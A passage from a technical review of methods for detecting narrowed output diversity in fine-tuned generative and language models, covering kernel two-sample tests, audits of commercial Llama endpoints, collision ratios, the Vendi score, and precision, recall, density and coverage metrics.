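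The experiment closest to comparing a reference model with a tuned one used StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator. Chen compared the generator with itself under truncation, which restricts its random inputs to more typical values. As truncation became stronger, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.70, 0.51 and 0.22, precision rose from 0.82 to 0.96, and the signed ZID reading went from −23 to −441 and −1,216. FID and KID also ranked the settings correctly, as almost any score would with 5,000 faces per sample and such a strong effect. In these sweeps, ZID mainly adds the direction of the change.

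ZID cannot always identify that direction. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, it indicated under-dispersion when the model generated images in 5 steps but gave conflicting signs at 15 and 25 steps, although the overall test rejected the null hypothesis in all three cases.

### Related experiments on text

The nearest counterpart for text comes from Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. They took scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with known topics, varied which topics the candidate text covered, and calculated two scores from the embeddings:

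fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

N is the average distance from a candidate text to its nearest reference text. W is the smallest average distance the candidate texts would have to move to match the reference distribution. κ is the average distance between two random reference texts.

Fidelity and diversity distinguish the two first-name models, although MMD² and total variation had the same values for both. If any two different names are a distance of 1 apart, κ is 0.9. The five-name model gives only old names, so N is 0, but half of its probability would have to move to the lost names, so W is 0.5. Its fidelity is 1 and its diversity is 0.57. For the replacement model, N and W are both 0.5, because half of its answers are new names that would have to move anyway. Its fidelity is 0.57 and its diversity is 1.

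In the topic experiments, the diversity score followed the planted changes in variety. Wang and colleagues also generated several sets of school mathematics problems with increasing variety. The more varied sets scored higher on diversity and similarly on fidelity, and models fine-tuned on them did better on held-out problems. Because these results are scores rather than rejection rates, they do not show how many texts a test would need to detect a given loss of diversity. Two finite samples from the same model would also score below 1, and an analyst would have to shuffle the sample labels to find out how far below is normal.

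Kernel tests on text embeddings can keep their false positive rate close to the intended level. In *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026), tests on embedded oncology notes with 1,500 observations rejected the null hypothesis in about 6% of runs when the distributions were the same and 83% when they differed. But an embedding may leave out the part of the text that changed. *SOL* (2026) replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts and found that MAUVE, a score that compares how often texts fall into different clusters, did not detect the change. MAUVE often takes its embedding from a language model's last hidden state, which is insensitive to changes early in the text. Such an embedding might not show that a tuned model begins all its stories the same way.

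It can also matter which sample's neighbours are counted. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a test for natural language that counts how many of the reference points' nearest neighbours are also reference points, and rejects when the count is unusually high. In high dimensions, points in the more varied sample often have their nearest neighbours in the less varied one, so narrowing in the tuned model would tend to lower this count, and the test could miss the change. If the test instead counted how many of the tuned responses' nearest neighbours are also tuned responses, the same narrowing should raise the count.

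## Tests run on altered language models and commercial APIs

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 applied two-sample tests to text from language models. In most of the experiments, the researchers altered the model or its instructions themselves, so they knew when a test should reject. None of the tests was designed to distinguish narrowing from other changes, but the results show how easily the tests detect fine-tuning. In a few cases, the range of the altered model's outputs had clearly changed too.

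### Rounding, watermarks and light fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues altered open models, originally at full 32-bit precision, in ways that a company selling access to them might. In some cases they rounded the weights to 16, 8 or 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. In others they added a watermark, which shifts token probabilities so that software can later recognize the text. Each of the 25 prompts contained 100 characters from a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, and the model continued the passage for up to 50 tokens. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of prompts.

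The MMD test with the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% when it used an average of ten responses per prompt from each version. The table gives its power in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 |
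| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 |

Power varied widely around the median. The test always detected 8-bit rounding in Llama-3 70B but almost never in Llama-3.1 8B. Power also varied with the prompts. With Llama-3 8B, power against 8-bit rounding was 100% for French passages and 11% for English ones. An analyst can't assume that the test will have the same power on a new model or set of prompts.

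Power against 16-bit rounding was much lower and rose only slowly as the number of responses per prompt increased from 10 to 100. Other tests eventually detected 16-bit rounding every time. Gao and colleagues concluded that the Hamming kernel has difficulty capturing what this rounding changes. The kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so the change may lie in how tokens combine.

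The exact-match kernel was ineffective on the Wikipedia prompts because 50-token continuations rarely repeat. It rejected the null hypothesis in only 4% to 5% of runs on those prompts. On 20 programming problems, it detected 4-bit rounding in 77% of runs.

One experiment changed the range of outputs in a known direction. Gao and colleagues compared three models at temperature 1 with the same models at 0.5, which narrows the outputs, and at 1.5, which widens them. The test rejected in nearly every run at 0.5 and in 97% to 100% of runs at 1.5, so a rejection alone did not show whether the outputs had narrowed or widened.

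The fine-tuning experiment used two versions of Llama-3 8B, each trained on 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate. One was trained on other Wikipedia passages and the other on programming exercises, and both then continued the usual Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples, which took 42 training steps, the test had a power of more than 50% for both versions, so even training on code had detectably changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Power rose sooner for the version trained on Wikipedia.

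Most practical fine-tuning involves far more training than this, so an omnibus test with a few hundred responses will almost always reject afterwards. That result adds little to what the analyst already knew. A failure to reject would be more surprising, and could mean that the tuning hardly affected the responses to those prompts or that the kernel was not sensitive to the change.

Different models were even easier to tell apart. Gao and colleagues compared text from 13 models character by character, because models split text into tokens differently. The test distinguished every pair in every run, except for some pairs within the Llama family. But comparing characters made subtle changes harder to detect. The test's power to detect 8-bit rounding of Llama-3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, and reached 96% only with 50 responses per prompt. Commercial APIs often return plain text without the tokens,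 so an outside auditor may need these larger samples.

### The audit of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers. An endpoint is one model served by one provider, and all of these ran a Llama 3 or 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Many providers routinely run models at 16-bit precision, so the audit rejected only if an endpoint's sample differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. The researchers ran the test on each of ten samples per endpoint and flagged the endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected. For the 8-billion-parameter models, they used programming problems and general instructions as well as Wikipedia passages.

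The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Two were borderline, with rejection rates of 59% for Groq's Llama-3.1 70B and 58% for Amazon's Llama-3 70B. A separate breakdown by prompt set gives a rate of only 32% for the Amazon endpoint.

Some of the other 20 endpoints may have been running altered models. Gao and colleagues applied the same rule to models they had altered themselves. It almost never rejected the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, and it rejected the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B in only 12% of tests, so a provider could have served either one and passed.

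Perplexity's Llama-3 8B looks most like a case of narrowing. One prompt breaks off partway through a reference to a book of interviews about horror films. The three continuations printed from the reference model differ in publisher, date or form, while all three from Perplexity give the same publisher and the year 1988. Gao and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's distribution had lower entropy, meaning it was less spread out. They based this on reading samples, because the test had shown only that the distributions differed.

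The estimated distance does not show whether Perplexity's responses were more or less alike than the reference model's either. Comparing the average similarity within each sample would have shown this. The distance was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's version also solved none of the programming problems, compared with 17% for the reference model, so it had changed in more than variety.

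Across pairs of versions, a larger MMD tended to go with a larger difference in accuracy on the programming problems (R² = 0.39), but the more distant version was sometimes the more accurate one, so a large MMD does not by itself indicate a loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues recommend that users read the outputs whenever the estimated distance is large.

These results describe the endpoints as they were in the summer of 2024, and the models are also from that year. Anyscale withdrew its service while the researchers were still collecting data, and Together had changed the template it wrapped around prompts by October. The experiments with deliberately altered models are less dated because they measure how the test behaves.

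### Betting on a change in one score

Developers often expect fine-tuning to change a model and want to know only whether one property has got worse. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this situation in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. A function scores each response from 0 to 1, for toxicity, for example, and the test compares the scores of the original and fine-tuned models. The analyst can check the result after every batch of responses and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

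The test works like a series of bets that the models differ, starting with a wealth of 1:

1. Give the next prompt to both models and score one response from each. Call the reference model's score b and the tuned model's score b′.
2. Convert both scores with a small neural network φ, whose output always lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The network has learned from earlier responses to give higher values to scores that are more typical of the reference model.
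3. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance.
4. Reject if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.
5. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores as well and go back to the first step.

If ε is 0 and the two models' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so the bets neither gain nor lose on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the analyst checks. This bound requires the network to place each bet before it learns from the scores it is betting on, much as a classifier test needs held-out responses.

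If the scores do differ, a good network makes the wealth grow. At an average growth of 1% per prompt, the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. With a tolerance ε above zero, the null hypothesis becomes that the distance between the score distributions is at most ε, where the distance is the largest difference in average φ that any network of the allowed kind can produce. The tolerance subtracts about ε from the growth at each prompt. With ε = 0.0038, the same network would need about 490 prompts, and if its average gain were smaller than ε, the wealth would shrink.

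Richter and colleagues first tested the version of the test without a tolerance. They removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B by fine-tuning each on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints along the way. They scored the toxicity of the responses with Perspective API, an automatic tool. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a difference in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones. When they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

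Analysts who repeat an ordinary test after every batch lose this protection. In the same kind of comparison, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated every 25 prompts raised false alarms for two of the three models, in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%) per model. The betting test raised one false alarm for Llama. With counts this small, the theory is a better reason than this experiment to prefer the betting test.

Richter and colleagues chose a tolerance by measuring the effect of a change that an auditor might accept. Changing the sampling settings moved Llama 3's toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned five versions of the model, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation and mathematics. With this tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions in every run. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences,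 scored higher for toxicity than one that other developers had tuned to refuse fewer requests.

In a second case, the score was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The tolerance was the distance produced by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model with much better scores, after only 100 prompts in nearly every run. It found no difference between larger versions of the two models in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Their mean BLEU scores were 0.079 for Llama and 0.123 for Aya, but the worked examples alone had raised Llama's score to 0.121, so the gap between the models fell within the tolerance.

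A tuned model can narrow drastically without changing the distribution of such scores. Suppose that, for every prompt, half of the reference model's responses have a toxicity of 0.1 and half have 0.3. The tuned model gives one fixed response to each prompt, which scores 0.1 for half of the prompts and 0.3 for the rest. It has collapsed completely on every prompt, but its scores across all prompts have the same distribution as the reference model's. The betting test uses one response per prompt from each model and compares only the scores, so it would have no power to detect the collapse.

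How the tolerance is set creates another problem for detecting narrowing. The accepted change in sampling settings raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and lowered the top-p limit from 0.9 to 0.7, and both settings control the range of outputs. Accepting this change is reasonable in an audit of toxicity, but it could cause a test for narrowing to tolerate the narrowing it is meant to detect. The score would need to measure variety directly, for instance as the similarity of two responses to the same prompt.

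### Text features and a recurring novel

Dima and colleagues ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on simple text features, which required no specialized scoring model. They tested five OpenAI models, ranging from text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI had retired all but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by the time the study appeared. Each model generated 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets.

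With 8,800 texts per sample, word count and the share of long words reliably separated the models, but reading ease and the number of common verbs failed to do so for some pairs.

Dima and colleagues also asked how small a change the test could detect if a provider replaced a model while the analyst was still collecting text. They started with texts from text-davinci-003, replaced a fixed share of them with texts from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at each step, and compared each collection with the next. Each collection had 22,000 texts, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the test rejected the null hypothesis.

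| Feature | 10% replaced per step | 4% | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Vocabulary range (MTLD) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Vocabulary range (Maas) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence embedding reduced to one number | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word count did best because the newer model wrote much longer texts, at about 284 tokens each compared with 107. This difference is real but unrelated to variety. The two measures of vocabulary range have much the same purpose but differed greatly in sensitivity, so the choice of formula can determine whether a test rejects the null hypothesis.

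The percentages are not estimates of power, because each model had written only 22,000 texts and neighbouring collections must have shared most of theirs. This overlap removes much of the chance variation that fresh texts would have produced, and it probably explains the sudden drops from 97% or 100% to zero.

The last experiment used Meta's Llama 3 70B, which wrote 3,000 short reviews of imaginary books under each of three sets of standing instructions. The first set was plain. The second added that the model was the darkest and saddest ever, and the third that it was the brightest and happiest, but both told the model to ignore the addition. The test on sentiment detected both additions easily. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad addition and, surprisingly, to 0.48 with the happy one. The standard deviation rose from 0.53 to 0.61 with the sad addition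 and to 0.56 with the happy one, so the reviews varied more by this measure.

The paper prints one review from each set. All three praise the same invented novel, *The Whispering Walls* by Emilia Grey, and one names the heroine Elara. Three examples, perhaps chosen for their similarity, can't show how often the model wrote about it. A test on sentiment can't show this either, because the scores could have been exactly the same if all 9,000 reviews had been about that novel.

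### Similarity to the reference responses

The test of Rauba and colleagues compares two sets of cosine similarities between response embeddings. One set comes from pairs of reference responses, and the other from pairs with one response from each model. The test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that is always finite, to measure how much the two sets differ, then shuffles the responses to compute a p-value.

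The test leaves out the similarities between pairs of tuned responses, which are the most direct evidence of narrowing and which the analyst could compute without any further output from either model. As a result, it can miss a loss of range. With exact matches as the similarity, the probability of a match is 0.1 both between two reference answers and between a reference answer and one from the five-name model. The two sets of similarities therefore have the same distribution, and the test cannot detect that half of the names have disappeared. For the replacement model, whose range has changed but not narrowed, the second probability is 0.05, and the test would reject given enough answers.

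A contraction is easier for the test to detect because it moves the tuned responses closer to the reference responses than the reference responses are to each other. But the divergence does not show which set of similarities is higher, so the result would not reveal the direction of the change.

Most of the experiments changed the prompt. In one, Rauba and colleagues asked models a medical question and told them to act as one of eight characters, including a doctor, a nurse, a comedian and a child. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles produced a significant change, while five of the eight comparisons with non-medical roles did. In another experiment, they changed details of a patient's record. Some changes, such as a different name, should not affect the medical advice, while others, such as a higher cholesterol level, should. They ranked the models' reliability using the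 rejection rates for the two kinds of change.

The results for the roles depended heavily on the embedding model. With OpenAI's ada-002, the test found no significant change in GPT-3.5 for any medical role. With each of three other embedding models, it found a significant change for all eight roles, including doctor and nurse. The choice of distance also affected the results. For the doctor role, the change was not significant with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the p-value was below 0.001 with an energy distance. The paper's figures don't support its claim that the decisions were consistent across distances.

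In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the model, as one would to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. With GPT-4 as the reference, they found significant differences for only two of the other models, SmolLM and Llama 3.1. They describe most models as aligned with GPT-4, but it is more likely that the test lacked power, since Gao and colleagues could tell almost any two models apart with 250 responses from each. Rauba and colleagues do not state how many responses they sampled, although they acknowledge that the result depends on that number.

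## Measures of repetition and coverage

Unlike omnibus tests, directional measures can show whether a tuned model's range has shrunk. Measures of repetition compare a model's responses with each other. Measures of coverage estimate how much of one model's output lies within the other model's range. An analyst needs both, because the five-name and replacement models have each lost half of the old names, but only the five-name model repeats itself more.

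### Estimating the collision ratio

The collision ratio is the tuned model's collision probability divided by the reference model's, and a value above 1 indicates narrowing. For the five-name model, 100 answers from each model give a ratio of 2 with a standard error of about 0.1. With 20 answers from each, the standard error is about 0.5, so the analyst has to combine results from many prompts.

The ratios for single prompts can be combined by taking their median, but a prompt has no ratio if no two of its reference answers match. The alternative is to average the collision probabilities across prompts and then divide, which lets prompts with fixed answers dominate. For example, if an evaluation has one factual question that both models always answer identically and one request for a first name, the ratio for the five-name model is (1 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.1), or 1.09.

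The kernel version has a similar problem. Suppose two unrelated stories have a similarity of 0.6, two near-copies have a similarity of 1, and fine-tuning doubles the chance of a near-copy from 0.1 to 0.2. The expected similarity rises only from 0.64 to 0.68, a ratio of 1.06. A ratio close to 1 may therefore reflect a large change in how often near-copies occur, and ratios from different kernels are not comparable.

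### Why training can move the ratio either way

The ratio can also be used to compare a model with people. Skobelev and colleagues used it this way to test whether supervised fine-tuning tends to make models repetitive. Suppose 90% of people answer "yes" to a question and 10% answer "no". The collision probability is then 0.82. A model that answers "yes" 99% of the time has a collision probability of 0.98, and one that answers "yes" 70% of the time has 0.58. Neither model matches people, because the first is too repetitive and the second is too varied.

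Fine-tuning the same model repeatedly on fresh samples of human answers would give slightly different results each time. Let pᵢ be the human probability of answer i, bᵢ the model's average error for that answer across these runs, and V the variance of the model's probabilities between runs, added up over all answers. Then

average C(model) − C(human) = V + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The first two terms can only increase repetition. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers. For the model whose answer is "yes" 70% of the time, the errors are −0.2 and +0.2. If every run gives that result, V is 0, the second term is 0.08 and the third is −0.32, so the gap is −0.24. When people choose all the answers equally often, the third term is zero and any error makes the model's answers more repetitive than people's.

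Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap that holds for any two distributions and any kernel with values between 0 and 1:

|C(P) − C(Q)| ≤ √KL(P‖Q)

1. A collision probability is the average of the kernel over pairs of independent responses.
2. The kernel lies between 0 and 1, so the two averages differ by at most the total variation between the two distributions of pairs.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2).
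4. The KL divergence between the distributions of pairs is twice the divergence for single responses, so the factors of 2 cancel.

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the KL divergence from the training examples' distribution to the model's. With enough data and successful training, the model's variety must therefore approach that of the examples, so if the examples are repetitive, the model will narrow.

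A small gap does not guarantee a small divergence. The replacement model, for example, has a gap of zero and an infinite divergence. The bound can also be very loose: with P and Q swapped, it allows a gap of 0.83 for the five-name model, whose actual gap is 0.1. For long responses the bound is often useless, because divergences add up over tokens and a gap can never exceed 1. At a divergence of 0.01 per token, the bound reaches 1 after 100 tokens.

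### Survey answers and programs

To test the prediction, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned two Google Gemma models and two Alibaba Qwen3.5 models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The first experiments used answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the answer options. The researchers computed the model's collision probability directly from the probabilities it gave the options, so this figure had no sampling error. They estimated the human collision probability from pairs of respondents in the same group.

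Before tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers were spread over about one-third to two-thirds as many effective choices as people's answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. A small amount of tuning made this model worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.22. But beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. For respondents whose answers were not used in training, the final medians were between 1.01 and 1.05.

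A model with a ratio near 1 could still distribute its answers differently from people. Before tuning, the median total variation distance between model and human answers was at least 0.318 for every combination of model and survey, including those with Qwen3.5-2B, whose answers were about as varied as the respondents'. Tuning on all the data reduced the median to between 0.057 and 0.109.

The last experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. The kernel compared the structure of two programs by counting how many parts of one would have to change to produce the other. Median ratios before tuning ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models more varied than the human programmers and both Gemma models less varied. Tuning moved all four closer to 1. The comparison covers only parseable programs, which left one model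 with 986 of the 2,647 problems before tuning. When Skobelev and colleagues restricted the comparison to problems available both before and after tuning, all four medians still moved closer to 1.

In the CodeNet experiment, the Qwen models narrowed relative to their own starting points, which brought them closer to human variety. A ratio between tuned and reference models can therefore show that a model narrowed, but whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wanted.

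### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng proposed another way to calculate the effective number of responses in *The Vendi Score* (2022). Its kernel must give every response a similarity of 1 to itself and be positive semidefinite, so that no eigenvalue in the calculation is negative.

1. Put the similarities between all n responses in an n × n matrix K.
2. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. As *VendiRL* (2025) explains, dividing by n makes them add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the formula for entropy.
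3. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score runs from 1, when all the responses are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75. With the exact-match kernel, the eigenvalues are the frequencies of the distinct responses. If the samples occur in the expected proportions, the score is 10 for the reference model, 5 for the five-name model and 10 for the replacement model, which equals 1/C in each case.

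The two numbers differ when some responses are much more common than others. Suppose a reference model gives one response half the time and 50 others 1% of the time each. It has 3.9 effective choices by 1/C and 14.1 by the Vendi formula. If fine-tuning replaces the 50 rare responses with a single one, both numbers fall to 2, so the Vendi score is much more sensitive to the loss of rare responses.

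However, a small sample contains few of those rare responses, so 20 responses from the reference model in this example would typically score about 6, not 14. *The Vendi Score* shows that the estimated entropy is too low on average and that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The analyst should therefore compare models only on samples of the same size. With equal samples, if both models could write thousands of different stories, 20 stories from each may still score close to 20, even if one model has a far larger range.

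The kernel also affects how many responses the score needs to converge. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that samples below 10,000 were large enough for kernels based on a limited number of features, such as the cosine similarity of embeddings. With a Gaussian kernel, the scores had not converged at these sizes. Larger samples take much longer to score, because the time to find the eigenvalues grows with n³, where n is the number of responses. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), this falls to nd² when the number of embedding dimensions, d, is far smaller than n.

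### Support size from duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used duplicates to estimate how many different images a generator could produce. Their method relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a model gives N equally likely responses, a batch of about 1.2√N has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The test has four steps:

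1. Draw a batch of s outputs.
2. Have software find the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, estimate the support size as roughly s².

For the first-name models, a sample of four answers from the reference model contains a duplicate 50% of the time, and a sample of three from the five-name model contains one 52% of the time. The resulting estimates, 16 and 9, are too high but rank the two models correctly.

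Arora and Zhang applied the test to several generative adversarial networks trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Two produced near-duplicates in at least half of all batches of about 400 images, which suggests that they could generate no more than 160,000 distinct faces. A third needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. The range of another network, trained on ten classes of small photographs, varied greatly between classes. Batches of 50 were enough to find duplicates among cars and frogs, while aeroplanes and ships needed batches of 500. A language model's range could likewise vary greatly between prompts.

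*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday calculation assumes equally likely outputs. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other. A batch of 20 images will probably include a duplicate, although the support is enormous. They accept this because producing one image so often would itself be a fault. The expected number of matching pairs in a batch of s outputs is s(s − 1)C/2, so the test comes closer to measuring the effective number of choices, 1/C, than to measuring the size of the support.

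In text, stock phrases and refusals can produce duplicates even when a model's other answers are varied. If a fixed refusal makes up 5% of a model's answers, about half of all batches of 34 will contain it at least twice. Arora and Zhang saw a similar effect when they tested images of bedrooms. The most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 images.

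If a batch of 100 responses contains no duplicates, it is unlikely that 1,650 or fewer different responses make up practically all of the model's output. If they did, the chance of a duplicate would have been at least 95% with equally likely responses, and higher with unequal probabilities.

### Precision and recall

Unlike repetition measures, precision and recall show which responses a model has kept. Precision is the share of the tuned model's output that lies in the reference model's support, and recall is the share of the reference model's output that lies in the tuned model's support.

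| Reference model | Tuned model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names | Five of them | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten names | Five of them and five new | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five names | All of them and five new | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten names | Five new names | 0 | 0 |

MMD² and total variation are each the same across the first three rows, but precision and recall distinguish all three. A precision of 1 with a recall below 1 indicates the subset relation. In the earlier example with Anna and Ben, the contained and mixed models had the same three average similarities. Both also have a recall of 0.4, but precision is 1 for the contained model and 0.5 for the mixed one.

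Precision and recall can both be perfect after severe narrowing. If a tuned model still gives all ten names, but gives one of them 90% of the time and each of the others about 1.1% of the time, both scores are 1 with a minimum probability of 0.01, while the collision ratio is about 8. By contrast, the replacement model's loss shows up in recall but not in the collision ratio.

For longer texts, the analyst has to estimate the supports with nearest-neighbour balls, as Radzikowski and Modrzejewski did. Suppose again that four reference responses have 40, 80, 120 and 160 words and four tuned responses have 85, 95, 105 and 115. With k = 1, the reference balls have a radius of 40 and together cover 0 to 200 words. All the tuned responses fall in that range, so precision is 1. The tuned balls have a radius of 10 and together cover 75 to 125 words. Only the reference responses with 80 and 120 words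 fall in that range, so recall is 0.5.

Outliers can distort these estimates badly. If the tuned response with 115 words had 400 instead, its nearest neighbour would be 295 words away, and its ball would stretch from 105 to 695 words. The ball would then contain the reference response with 160 words, and recall would rise to 0.75, even though the tuned model had not given any response close to 160 words long.

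### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues introduced density and coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) because of this sensitivity to outliers. They also objected that precision and recall don't reach their ideal values for two identical distributions, and that the choice of k is arbitrary. Both new scores use balls only around the reference points. Coverage is the fraction of these balls that contain a tuned response. In the example with lengths it is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when the 400-word response replaces the 115-word one, because the 400-word response falls in none of the reference balls.

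Coverage also has a known expected value when fine-tuning has not changed the output distribution. With samples of equal size, a reference ball contains no fine-tuned samples only if the k points nearest its center in the pooled sample all come from the reference model. For k = 5 and continuous data, the chance of this is about 1 in 32, so coverage should average about 0.97. Recall's baseline, by contrast, depends on the data.

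Density counts how many reference balls contain a response, while precision only checks whether at least one does. A reference outlier with a huge ball therefore adds at most 1/k to a response's score. However, density can exceed 1. It is 2 in the example with lengths because every tuned response lies in two balls, so a high density may mean only that the tuned responses are clustered in the middle of the reference set.

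### Objections and replies

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current scores of fidelity (how realistic the outputs are) and diversity are flawed. They tested six pairs of scores, including precision and recall, and density and coverage, on artificial data for which they knew how a good score should behave. Every score failed many of the checks. Several of the failures bear directly on narrowing:

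- When nine of ten clusters disappeared one at a time, recall and coverage both responded correctly. When the nine became rarer together, coverage still did so but recall failed. (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's mode drops showed the same weakness in recall.)
- When the two samples differed greatly along one dimension but not along many others, no score behaved correctly. The identical dimensions drown out the difference in a straight-line distance.
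- When two uniform distributions overlapped by 20%, none of the scores came close to 0.2, and none settled to a stable value once both samples had more than 1,000 points. Many were still changing at about 10,000.
- In high dimensions, density reached about 200 for some distributions that did not match. For identical ones it was about 1.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot show whether a model is good in absolute terms. For comparing models, they recommend checking how the scores depend on sample size and calculating several scores to see whether they agree.

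They also anticipate the objection that artificial data are too simple to represent real cases. They reply that simple data isolate one problem at a time, and that a score which fails on them is unlikely to work on more complicated data. They accept that a score need not be perfect to be useful, but say users must know which failures could affect their own data. For a fine-tuning evaluation, this is a strong argument for planting known changes in samples of the reference model's own responses before trusting any score.

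*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces new scores, including Clipped Density. In one example with k = 2, two good outputs each lie in three reference balls and a bad one lies in none. Their density values are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which average to a perfect 1. Clipped Density limits each output's value to 1, so the average falls to 2/3. It also limits the radius of each ball to the median radius, which reduces the influence of outliers in the reference sample.

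Clipped Coverage counts the tuned outputs in each reference ball, up to a maximum of k. If a kind of response becomes half as common, the balls around it will hold fewer tuned outputs, so the score should fall even if none of the balls is empty. Salvy and colleagues calculated how the score changes as useless outputs replace good ones and rescaled it so that 0.8 corresponds to 80% good outputs, which addresses the complaint about absolute values. But they tested their own scores, mostly on images, so an analyst would still need to check how they behave with text embeddings.

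### Precision and recall on language models

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, were the first to apply the two scores separately to a broad range of large language models. (They mention that Pillutla and colleagues had already run small experiments.) Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect 4,000 reference texts and 4,000 texts from the model.
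2. Compute an embedding of each text with the last layer of GPT-2 Large. Reduce the number of dimensions, keeping 90% of the variance of the pooled sample.
3. Estimate precision and recall with nearest-neighbour balls, using k = 4.

Both scores levelled off at about 3,000 texts. They moved towards 1 as k increased, because larger balls make the supports look larger. An evaluation with 20 answers per prompt has far fewer than 3,000 texts for each prompt, so it would have to pool answers across prompts. An answer to one prompt might then cover a reference answer to another.

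A test with news articles resembled the case of the name models. The reference contained articles about world affairs and sport. One imitation covered only world affairs, and another covered both topics plus business and technology. MAUVE, which gives a single score, was almost identical for the two imitations, but precision and recall showed that the first had lost a topic and the second had added others.

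Le Bronnec and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and other models the first ten words of web pages and compared their continuations with human text. Models tuned to follow instructions had higher precision and lower recall than their pre-trained versions, meaning that more of their text resembled human text but they covered less of its range. Larger models had higher recall. In a biography-writing task, adding examples to the prompt considerably raised the tuned models' recall, so changing the prompt could recover some of the missing range.

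Creative writing had no human reference, so the models were compared with each other. Relative to Llama 2 70B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. With the roles reversed, Llama had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.98. So Mistral's outputs appeared to lie almost entirely within Llama's range but not to cover all of it. This is close to the subset relation, although neither model was tuned from the other. The result is tentative because the outputs were pooled from 50 prompts and the recall of 0.83 had a standard deviation of 0.08 across repeated runs.

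### Coverage relative to a human sample

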